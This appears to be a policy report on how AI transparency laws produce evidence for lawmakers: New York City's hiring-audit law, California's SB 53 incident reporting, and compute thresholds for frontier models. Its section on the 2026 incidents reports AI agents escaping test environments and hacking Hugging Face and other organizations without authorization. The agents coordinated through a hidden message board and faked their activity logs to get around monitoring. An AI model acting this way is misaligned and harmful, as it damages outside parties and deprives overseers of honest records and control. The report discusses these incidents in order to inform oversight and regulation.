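The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of a human. Suppose two employers buy the same software to score résumés. One gives the score 60% of the weight and the interview 40%, while the other weights them equally. Only the first has to publish an audit, but an outsider can't see the weights. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

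Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The denominator is missing here too, because nobody knows how many employers should have published an audit. The number of audits also can't show how common these tools are or whether they are becoming fairer.

### Why the published audits look good

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, which could mean that the tools are fair or that audits with worse results were not published. In a related study, some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and that many tools on the market fall below 0.8. One employer in New York had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8.

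When employers choose which audits to publish, the public record can be misleading. Suppose 100 employers each use a covered tool, and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If 30 employers with ratios of at least 0.8 publish their audits and only one with a lower ratio does, 97% of the published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.8, even though only half of the tools have one.

An employer might save money by keeping a bad audit private. The fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published audit could help applicants win a discrimination suit that costs far more. The risk of federal enforcement has fallen since the study, because in 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission stopped pursuing complaints based only on unequal results, but applicants can still sue.

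Even published audits have gaps. Auditors may exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and they left out about a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The exclusion avoids unreliable results from tiny samples, but it also means the audits provide the least information about some of the people the law was supposed to protect.

### Enforcement and later laws

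In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found 17 potential violations at the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

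The city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. This fits what Wright and colleagues had found two years earlier. The city also depended on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software screened their résumés have no reason to complain about it. The agency promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better inspections could catch more violations but would not clarify the definition.

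State legislators have tried to fix the definition. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* describes bills that would cover tools even when a human manager plays the main role in a decision, and would let applicants sue the companies that make the tools. Legislators could have found the weakness in the definition by reading it, without the audit results.

The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) takes a smaller step and orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. The study could cover effects that a bias audit doesn't measure. Still, after more than two years of mandatory audits, the council evidently felt it needed another way to learn what these tools do.

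### The four tests of use

| Later action | Did the data exist in time? | Did officials cite them? | Did they change the content? | Could other sources have replaced them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's 50,000-mile minimum, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, they supplied the number | Not easily, because companies held the records |
| NHTSA's proposed national program, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Mainly the reporting terms | Partly |
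| New York State's hiring software bills | Yes, but few | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes, the weakness was visible in the law's text |

The mileage minimum is the strongest of these examples, but it relied on the most basic data companies reported, the number of miles driven. The DMV had asked for disengagement reports to measure how well the software drove, and it eventually gave up on that measure. The mileage records were still useful for a rule that nobody had written when reporting began.

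NHTSA's reports were more useful for investigations than this table suggests. They contributed to recalls, which can remove a dangerous defect without any new rule. SB 53's incident reports can't be used this way, because the law creates no agency that can order a developer to fix its product.

### Choosing what to report in advance

Disengagement reports failed because companies had to combine a fact with a judgment. Officials who don't yet know what rule they will need should start with facts that a machine can log the same way at every company, and ask for explanations separately. For example, an AI developer could report how many times its monitoring software stopped a model during internal use, along with the settings that triggered the stops, since a stricter monitor stops a model more often.

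NHTSA's order shows why the first incident reports should include usage figures, which SB 53 doesn't require. If two developers each report three incidents, lawmakers will want to know whether one model handled a thousand times as many tasks as the other. Usage figures filed from the start would also be easier to trust than old records requested later, as the refrigerant allowances showed. The school bus cases suggest collecting reports of some events that cause no harm, which SB 53's incident categories mostly exclude.

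Local Law 144 mainly shows that officials need to be able to check who has to report. SB 53 is better designed in this respect because its coverage depends on computing power and revenue, which an official could at least check. But it doesn't require developers to report that they had no incidents, whereas California's new vehicle regulations require companies to file a report even when they have no crash or system failure to declare. New York could similarly require every large employer to state whether it uses hiring software and to explain any exemption it claims. The 23 employers that told researchers by email that the law didn't apply to them had already provided part of this information.

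## What California's law revealed in its first year

California lawmakers also had to choose what SB 53 would require companies to report before anyone knew what would go wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organizations' computer systems without human direction. OpenAI's case was the best known, and Cal OES concluded that SB 53 did not require the company to report it. Lawmakers learned about these incidents almost entirely from sources other than SB 53 reports.

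### Frameworks that are hard to compare

Some large developers had safety frameworks before the law required them. Cal OES notes on its reporting page that the major developers had already made it a best practice to publish such frameworks. Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026.

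It is harder to tell whether every company required to publish a framework has done so. SB 53 doesn't require developers to register with the state, and no agency has to list the companies the law covers. A legislator would have to work out which companies qualify, partly from training figures that many of them keep secret, and then search their websites for frameworks.

The law also sets no particular standards for what companies disclose, as an analysis of the bill notes (California State Assembly, 2025). In its new framework, OpenAI says it will put each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But OpenAI also kept its older Preparedness Framework, which has different thresholds and doesn't assess loss of control.

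OpenAI used the older scale when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. It gave the model the highest rating for cyberattacks, "critical", according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). A reader can't confidently convert that rating into one of the newer framework's tiers, let alone compare it with another company's scale.

The EU may do more than California to make these documents comparable. OpenAI's four categories match those in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its framework uses the EU term "systemic risk". If other developers also write one document for both jurisdictions, California lawmakers should at least find the same headings in each developer's document.

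### No public count of reports

On August 10, 2026, two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, whether any reports had come in through the SB 53 portal. According to the transcript published by CalMatters, Snow said the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He didn't answer yes or no.

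No official appears to have published a number since then. The portal's page doesn't give one, and in late August *Reports to the Legislature*, Cal OES's list of what it has sent lawmakers, included nothing on SB 53. The agency hasn't broken the law, because the first yearly report isn't due until January 2027. Still, a total alone would be unlikely to reveal trade secrets, so Snow could probably have answered the question.

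Lawmakers know just as little about the confidential summaries of risks from internal use. Snow told them that Cal OES "can receive" these summaries each quarter, but did not say whether any had arrived. On the default schedule, each large developer would have owed about two by the hearing. The summaries could be especially useful because the summer's incidents happened while companies were testing models internally.

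Seven months after the law took effect, Cal OES also still seemed to be working out how to run the system. Snow said that after the incidents the agency had briefed developers on their duties under SB 53 and scheduled more briefings. It was also writing standard procedures for responding to a report.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one released and the other an internal prototype. The models ran as agents, meaning they could carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI had reduced or turned off some of their usual safeguards to see what they could do.

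The agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They had inferred that the answers to the test might be there, according to the two committees' background paper for the August hearing. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agents had taken its own customers' data or gained broad access to the data of Hugging Face's customers.

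Hugging Face detected the intrusion. OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI in November. OpenAI published its first account on July 21.

OpenAI then allowed an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their August report is the source of many of the most striking details in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board where they could leave notes for one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

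OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 through July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far its security failed, or how effectively it responded.

At the hearing, OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said the company was using outside experts so as not to "mark our own homework". That fairly describes the work on the agents' behavior, but OpenAI chose which questions the experts could ask and left out the ones about its own conduct. A legislator deciding whether to require stronger safeguards would need to know why the existing ones failed.

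### Why OpenAI didn't have to report it

Snow's remark about the threshold could have meant that the attack did too little harm or that SB 53 didn't cover the models. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report on every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. This suggests that the agency was thinking about the type of incident, though it didn't say which words in the law ruled this one out.

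When agents escaped and attacked another company, OpenAI had no duty to report it as either a loss of control or a catastrophe, largely because of how the statute defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control is reportable only if it hurts someone, and there is no sign that the attack did, or that it caused a full catastrophe. Yet large developers must explain in their frameworks how they would prevent catastrophic cyberattacks by AI and escapes from human control, as Fortune (2026) notes.

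The closest fit is the deception category, which doesn't require harm. Faking activity logs looks very much like an attempt to get around monitoring. The law exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it, but this test was about hacking. The category would then apply only if the agents' behavior also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI could argue that it didn't, because it had removed safeguards that its released models have. Lindsay told the committees that the conditions did not represent normal deployment. But SB 53 also covers catastrophic risks from models that companies use only internally. Hundreds of agents working together to break into another company could reasonably count as a sign of such a risk.

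Cal OES may not have known about the faked logs when Snow spoke, because the outside investigators published their report later that month. Any duty to report that depends on the details of an incident has this problem. The company usually has the details first, so it is the first to decide whether it must report, and the state may not learn enough to disagree.

Lindsay said he couldn't yet give the committees a legal classification of the incident because OpenAI was still investigating. A critical safety incident must be reported within 15 days of discovery, and the hearing took place 20 days after OpenAI's public disclosure. If the investigation had shown that the incident was reportable, the report would already have been late.

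Lawmakers misread the definition too. Bauer-Kahan said a loss of control was reportable only if it could foreseeably lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Under the law, one actual injury would be enough. The committees' background paper mentions death, injury and $1 billion in damage but omits the deception category. If the committee that analyzed SB 53 made these mistakes, companies may also disagree about what they have to report.

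Cal OES is right that a law on catastrophic risk shouldn't require a report on every stolen password, but a narrower duty could have covered this attack without doing so. Snow told the committees that these incidents differed from the cyber threats his agency usually briefs them on because "there was no attacker". A duty to report any case in which a model breaks into an outsider's systems without human direction would exclude ordinary hacking, and it wouldn't require anyone to judge how close the event had come to a catastrophe.

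Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. This is plausible because SB 1047 defined a reportable incident partly by whether it increased the risk of critical harm, without requiring that anyone had already been hurt. The definition also explicitly included a model acting autonomously without a user's request. But developers could still have argued about how much the risk had increased.

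### The other incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found the three intrusions it announced on July 30. These had a different cause. An outside company running the tests had left them connected to the internet, although Anthropic's model, Claude, was told in its instructions that it had no access. Claude then broke into three organizations whose names resembled those of the invented targets. Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, said Claude had not escaped from anything.

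Guru said one of the models involved wasn't a frontier model. SB 53's incident reports concern frontier models, so that case would probably have fallen outside the law even if someone had been hurt. The cases also don't fit the deception category well, since nothing in Guru's account suggests that Claude was trying to deceive Anthropic.

Meta also disclosed that its systems had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. In early September, Reuters tied OpenAI to another incident, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. SB 53 didn't cover any of these incidents either, according to Mission Local.

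Together with the Hugging Face attack, this makes at least six known intrusions. If Cal OES treats them all the same way, it could truthfully state in its first yearly report that developers had no critical safety incidents to report in 2026. Anyone who read only that report would think the year had been uneventful. The mandatory reports would then have revealed none of the known intrusions, even if every company had followed the law.

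### Promises that outsiders can check

At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She added that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. OpenAI, at least, accepts that the law now applies to it, and its critics have used what it publishes to test its compliance.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this model couldn't. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

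Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said it didn't look ambiguous to him. Fortune also reported that the Midas Project doubted OpenAI could prove the model lacked this kind of autonomy, because an earlier, less capable model had already topped benchmarks for it.

In September the group published a broader analysis alleging at least three violations that year. OpenAI had promised in its May framework to assign risk tiers, but Forlini found that it hadn't published any for three later releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September.

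OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to serious risks and said the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

This reply is somewhat convincing for cyberattacks, because OpenAI did publish a rating for Astra and a reader may learn as much from "critical" as from a tier number. It is much less convincing for loss of control, which the older framework doesn't assess. A published loss-of-control rating would have been especially useful after July, because lawmakers could have compared OpenAI's view of the danger with what its agents had just done.

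Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and by early December he had shown no public sign of acting on the allegation. His November lawsuit concerns the Hugging Face attack, and its caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The Midas Project's claims remain allegations until a court or an official decides the question.

Still, this dispute is probably the best example of SB 53 producing information that people could use. The law required OpenAI to publish its framework and its findings about new models, so a small nonprofit could compare them without access to the company. Legislators could learn from the dispute to require companies to report their results under the same headings as their promises.

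The dispute could also give companies another reason to promise less. SB 53 doesn't require risk tiers, so OpenAI could have avoided this accusation by leaving them out of its framework. Other developers may well notice this when they next revise their own frameworks.

### Where lawmakers got their facts

The table shows where some of the main facts came from.

| What became known | Who supplied it | Did SB 53 require it? |
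|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES |
| About 700 agents took part | METR and Redwood Research | No |
| Claude models broke into three organizations | Anthropic | No |
| Agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters | No |
| Promised risk tiers were missing from three releases | The Midas Project, from OpenAI's publications | Yes, it required the framework and summaries of risk assessments |

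The committees' background paper follows the same pattern, citing posts by OpenAI and Anthropic and a Politico article for the summer's incidents, but no company's SB 53 framework or transparency report. One passage places OpenAI's test in late July, while the next dates the hacking to July 9 through 13. A mandatory report would have had to include the date.

In some respects, the companies' voluntary accounts were more useful than the report SB 53 would have required. Anthropic explained what caused its incidents and what it had changed, neither of which an incident report has to include. Bauer-Kahan said the companies' accounts were "probably more helpful than what we're gonna get" under SB 53.

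The testimony also gave lawmakers some idea of the drawbacks a rule might have. Bauer-Kahan asked whether companies should cut off internet access during some tests. Guru replied that Anthropic was doing so for the time being, but that tests are more realistic when a model can reach the internet, as it can in normal use. Anthropic also tests models on simulated networks, and it wanted monitoring in place before resuming tests on the open internet. A legislature could use this information to write a rule that allowed supervised tests on the open internet instead of banning them.

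But the companies' openness depended partly on outside pressure. Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long. Anthropic deserves more credit, since it went looking for incidents that apparently nobody else had noticed, though Guru said OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the search. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the public might not have learned about either company's incidents that summer.

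Voluntary accounts can also leave out whole events. At the hearing, Lindsay said OpenAI was being "very transparent" about the Hugging Face incident. But lawmakers had no public account of the German website until Reuters reported on it several weeks later. Journalists can uncover undisclosed incidents, but they can't search every developer's test logs, so nobody knows how many similar incidents they have missed.

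The outside investigators could examine the agents' behavior in far more detail than any journalist, but only within the limits that OpenAI set. The Attorney General's lawsuit could go further, because the state can demand internal records. Those records would help prove or disprove his allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. But getting them could take years, and a settlement might keep many of them out of public view.

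A broader duty to report wouldn't necessarily have helped much with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI published its first account 12 days after the hacking began, by Hugging Face's count, so it would have met SB 53's 15-day deadline. The account also probably contained more than the short statement the law requires.

The duty could have made a bigger difference in May, when OpenAI detected irregular activity and agents hijacked the German website. If the law had covered escapes that hurt nobody, and OpenAI had understood what was happening, Cal OES might have heard about the problem by early June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Officials could then have asked OpenAI what it was doing about the problem and warned other developers to check their systems, though they couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop testing.

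State officials have since used the incidents to argue for stronger rules. Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to "revelations" about AI agents defeating companies' security. A November press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites "dozens of recent incidents" to support proposals that include wider incident reporting. Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. On the four tests of use, the evidence existed before these proposals and officials cited it, but most of it did not come from mandated disclosure.

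## Evidence for revising the definition of a frontier model

SB 53 requires only one agency, the California Department of Technology, to turn evidence into proposals for changing the law. Every year the department must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which companies and models the act covers. Definitions that wrongly exclude a developer also weaken the evidence for later rules, because that developer doesn't have to report anything. Ziosi and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

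### What the Department has to weigh

Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code sets an aim for each of three definitions. "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development. "Frontier developer" should apply to companies that are at the frontier themselves, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a page that reproduces the section, the agency must take five things into account:

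- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law (it must align with any federal definition that fits SB 53's purposes)
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a company can tell before it trains or releases a model that the law will cover it
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

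None of the five concerns how well a definition picks out dangerous models. The Department can still consider this, because it must also assess "recent evidence and developments" relevant to the law's purposes and keep the definitions in line with the scientific literature.

Developers' disclosures aren't on the list either. The Department may read the frameworks and transparency reports companies publish, but it doesn't have to. It collected comments through an online form, reviewed only those it received before June 1, 2026, and told people not to include confidential or proprietary information. That deadline passed several weeks before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems.

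The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators removed the Attorney General's power to revise a definition by regulation, so any change needs a new statute. The State of California's register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August 2026, and the Department doesn't appear to have filed the report since. Lawmakers may not wait for it. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53, on December 7.

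### Counting the operations

Researchers usually estimate the computing power used to train a language model with a short formula:

Training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

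Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10^11) on 30 trillion tokens (3 × 10^13). This takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below California's 10^26. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. If this takes another 7 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.06 × 10^26, which is above both thresholds.

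California's SB 53, as recorded in AGORA, counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies afterwards. A company also becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing power. SB 53 would therefore have covered the developer in the example from the first day if it had planned both stages from the start, but only from when it decided on the second stage if it did so later.

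The total can depend on what counts as reinforcement learning. Producing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six. If the model learns from everything it produces, a quarter of the 7 × 10^25 operations goes into producing attempts. A developer that left out those operations would report a total of 8.85 × 10^25 and conclude that the law didn't apply to it. The statute's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning probably includes them, but the Legislature could easily say so explicitly.

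The definition is harder to apply to companies that build on someone else's model. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, and the law counted Alibaba's original training, Airbnb might become a large frontier developer. Neither Airbnb nor the state could be sure whether it had, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much computing power it used to train Qwen.

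The definition of a frontier developer may already exclude Airbnb, since it refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". But this reading also excludes a company that takes a powerful downloadable model and makes it more dangerous with a little extra training. Curl suggests counting all the training but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. This would exclude Airbnb but create a new argument about what "substantial" means.

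### The missing number

SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose training compute, even in their transparency reports. A developer that publishes a report expressly to comply with SB 53 reveals that the model's training used more than 10^26 operations, but not how many more. Many companies publish similar documents for smaller models, so the existence of a report isn't a reliable sign that a model exceeds the threshold.

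*AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026) argues that companies should have to publish their training compute, which they already track. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, a summary by co-author Ritchie (2026), reports that none of the figures for the leading models come directly from the companies. Almost all the leading models of the past year lack even a rough outside estimate, and existing estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. If an estimate of 10^26 were that far off, the true figure could be as low as a third of the EU's threshold or as high as thirty times California's.

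Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, makes most of these estimates. When it knows a model's size and training data, it can use the formula above. Otherwise, it may estimate from the hardware. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, do about 10^26 operations. At 25%, they would do only 6.5 × 10^25. Someone who knew the exact number of chips could therefore still be wrong about whether SB 53 applied.

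As a last resort, Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could easily put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below California's threshold, but 2.2 times that is 1.4 × 10^26, which is above it.

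### How many models each threshold covers

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) compares the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations with the threshold of 10^26 in California and New York. The EU's threshold covers far more models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, that it thought had used at least 10^25 operations. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative, and eight of the 33 models had no numerical estimate.

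These figures are too old for a review due in January 2027, but no complete newer count exists. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of about 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It counted only models with a new training run, so several versions built on the same base count as one. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for each substantially modified version, so the number of reports could be higher.

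In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year over the long term, so someone has probably trained a larger model since. If so, the public record is out of date on the models SB 53 covers.

A count of models also doesn't show whether a threshold is in the right place. To judge that, the Department would need to know how many dangerous models fall on each side. Suppose there are 20 models above 10^26 and 40 between 10^25 and 10^26. Independent testers find that 12 of the larger models and four of the smaller ones can carry out a serious cyberattack. California's threshold of 10^26 would then cover 12 of the 16 dangerous models. Lowering it to 10^25 would cover the other four, along with 36 models that can't carry out such an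 attack.

Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what the law requires. A report on a model's basic features costs little, so it might make sense to collect 36 unnecessary reports to learn about four dangerous models. The change would be much harder to justify if every covered developer had to pay for months of outside testing. A legislature could therefore reasonably set a low threshold for disclosure and a higher one for substantive rules.

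### How well compute predicts danger

Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, which is why Epoch AI had some success inferring training compute from test scores. But it compared models of similar efficiency, using tests of subjects such as general knowledge and mathematics. It didn't try the method on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. These results don't show how well compute predicts a model's ability to help build a weapon or escape human control.

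However, Anthropic testified in August that one of the Claude models that broke into outside organizations wasn't a frontier model. This case shows that a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can cause the kind of incident lawmakers care about, though it can't show that smaller models pose catastrophic risks.

The computation needed to reach a given capability also falls as developers learn to train models more efficiently. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take about 5 × 10^25 by January 2027. California would have to cut its threshold roughly in half to keep covering equally capable models.

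The threshold would have to rise for the law to keep covering only the frontier. If the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, a threshold that kept pace with them would be about 7.5 × 10^26 operations by January 2027. That is higher than the estimate for Grok 4, so the law might not cover any model whose training compute outsiders have been able to estimate.

The Department's instructions favor raising the threshold, because they say the definition should apply to models at the frontier. But according to the Legislature's findings for SB 53, models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks too, which might require additional legislation. If the Department follows its instructions literally, it could recommend dropping models from the law just as they become capable enough to pose those risks. It would do better to explain in its report that covering frontier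 models and covering models that pose catastrophic risks require different thresholds, so legislators can choose between them.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", further widens the gap between compute and capability. Suppose training the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations, and the student has 40 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training the student took 2.4 × 10^24 operations, about a fortieth of California's threshold, but the student may do some tasks nearly as well as the teacher.

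Curl suggests that the law may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's. This would stop a developer from keeping a large model private and releasing only a copy that the law doesn't cover. But the change would also cover a tiny student that can do little more than summarize emails, because the teacher's 3 × 10^26 operations would count in full. Outsiders may also be unable to tell which teacher a developer used.

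Training compute also excludes the computation done when people use a model. The model with 200 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10^11 operations to produce one token. If it writes 10 million tokens while working on a problem instead of 1,000, it uses 10,000 times as much computation, and none of this counts toward the threshold. Running hundreds of agents together, as in the Hugging Face attack, doesn't add to a model's training compute either.

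The computing used to run AI models is growing quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates the growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, though the timing alone can't show how much either contributed. SB 53's definition of a frontier model counts the computing used for reinforcement learning but not for the long reasoning that the resulting models do for users.

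A yearly review may also be too slow. In October 2026, models that anyone can download were only six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The Department's first recommendations probably won't change the law before 2028.

### What the disclosures can contribute

SB 53's disclosures provide only a small part of the evidence for a good review.

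| Evidence the Department needs | What SB 53 disclosures supply | Where the rest could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models and companies above each threshold | Names of some covered models, without their compute | Figures from developers, or outside estimates |
| Dangerous capabilities at each level of compute | Large developers' summaries of their own assessments | The same tests on models above and below the threshold |
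| Use of distillation or other companies' models | Nothing required | Technical papers and questions to developers |
| Efficiency gains | Nothing required | Research comparing models over time |
| Computing at the time of use | Nothing required | Developers' records and estimates of chip use |
| Incidents involving smaller models | Voluntary reports to Cal OES | Victims, journalists and companies' own accounts |

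SB 53 encourages frontier developers to tell Cal OES about critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold. Several such reports would be direct evidence that the threshold was too high, but developers have little reason to file them if doing so would probably bring more of their models under the law.

A duty to report training compute would fill the first gap and help with the second. It would have to apply below the current threshold, for example from 10^25 operations, to cover the models that SB 53 misses. Companies worried about trade secrets could report a range, such as 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. The Department's review covers only the definitions, but it could still tell legislators that it lacked the figures to review them properly.

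### Other ways to decide who is covered

Bommasani and colleagues also recommend checking how early a company can know the answer, how easily anyone can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. The table compares the main options on similar criteria.

| Test | Can a company tell before training? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually, from its plans | Fairly, apart from distillation and borrowed models | Rarely at present |
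| Revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes | Easily for listed companies |
| Research spending | Roughly, from its budget | No, it must separate AI research from other work | With audited accounts |
| Measured capability | No, only predict it | No, officials must choose the tests | Yes, with access to the model |
| Number of users | No, only forecast it | Fairly, except for downloadable models | Partly |

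Revenue is the easiest test to apply, and California already uses it to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties. It is a sensible basis for deciding how much paperwork a company can afford, but it doesn't measure the risk of a model. A startup with $5 billion from investors and no sales falls below the $500 million threshold. Without the compute test, a supermarket chain with revenue above the threshold would face the heavier duties for experimenting with a chatbot. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size for roughly this reason, and cite DeepSeek as a fairly small company with an influential model.

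Research spending is closer to what matters, because it would include a developer that ran many medium-sized experiments instead of one huge training run. New York's original bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, and a Michigan bill would cover companies that spent $100 million in a year and at least $5 million on a single model. Those amounts are similar in scale to California's threshold of 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million using chips that do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. As chips improve, $100 million buys more training, so the amount of compute needed to reach a spending threshold would rise automatically. This would help a law meant to follow the frontier, but not one meant to cover every model with a given level of capability.

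Outsiders are starting to get some information about research budgets. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* estimates how much leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a voluntary account of how the company divides its computing power. For a legal test, though, every developer would have to define "research" the same way.

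A capability test would come closest to the law's purpose. US law similarly limits the lead in children's products regardless of what they cost to make. But laboratories know how to measure lead, while AI researchers still disagree about which tests reliably show that a model is dangerous. A company would also get the results only after training, too late for any duty meant to apply earlier. Developers who ran the tests themselves would also have a reason not to try hard to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities.

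The number of users is a better guide to how many people an ordinary failure would affect. The EU imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For catastrophic risk, the measure is inadequate because an unreleased model has no outside users. A threshold based on users would not have covered the OpenAI prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

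### Keeping or replacing the threshold

The best argument for keeping a compute threshold is that companies can use it to identify a model that will need extra care earlier than they could with any other test. Developers have to plan and pay for a large training run in advance, so the law can impose duties before the model exists. The threshold also spares most small companies, because few can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. New York uses the same figure, and a different test in California would make the two states' reports harder to compare.

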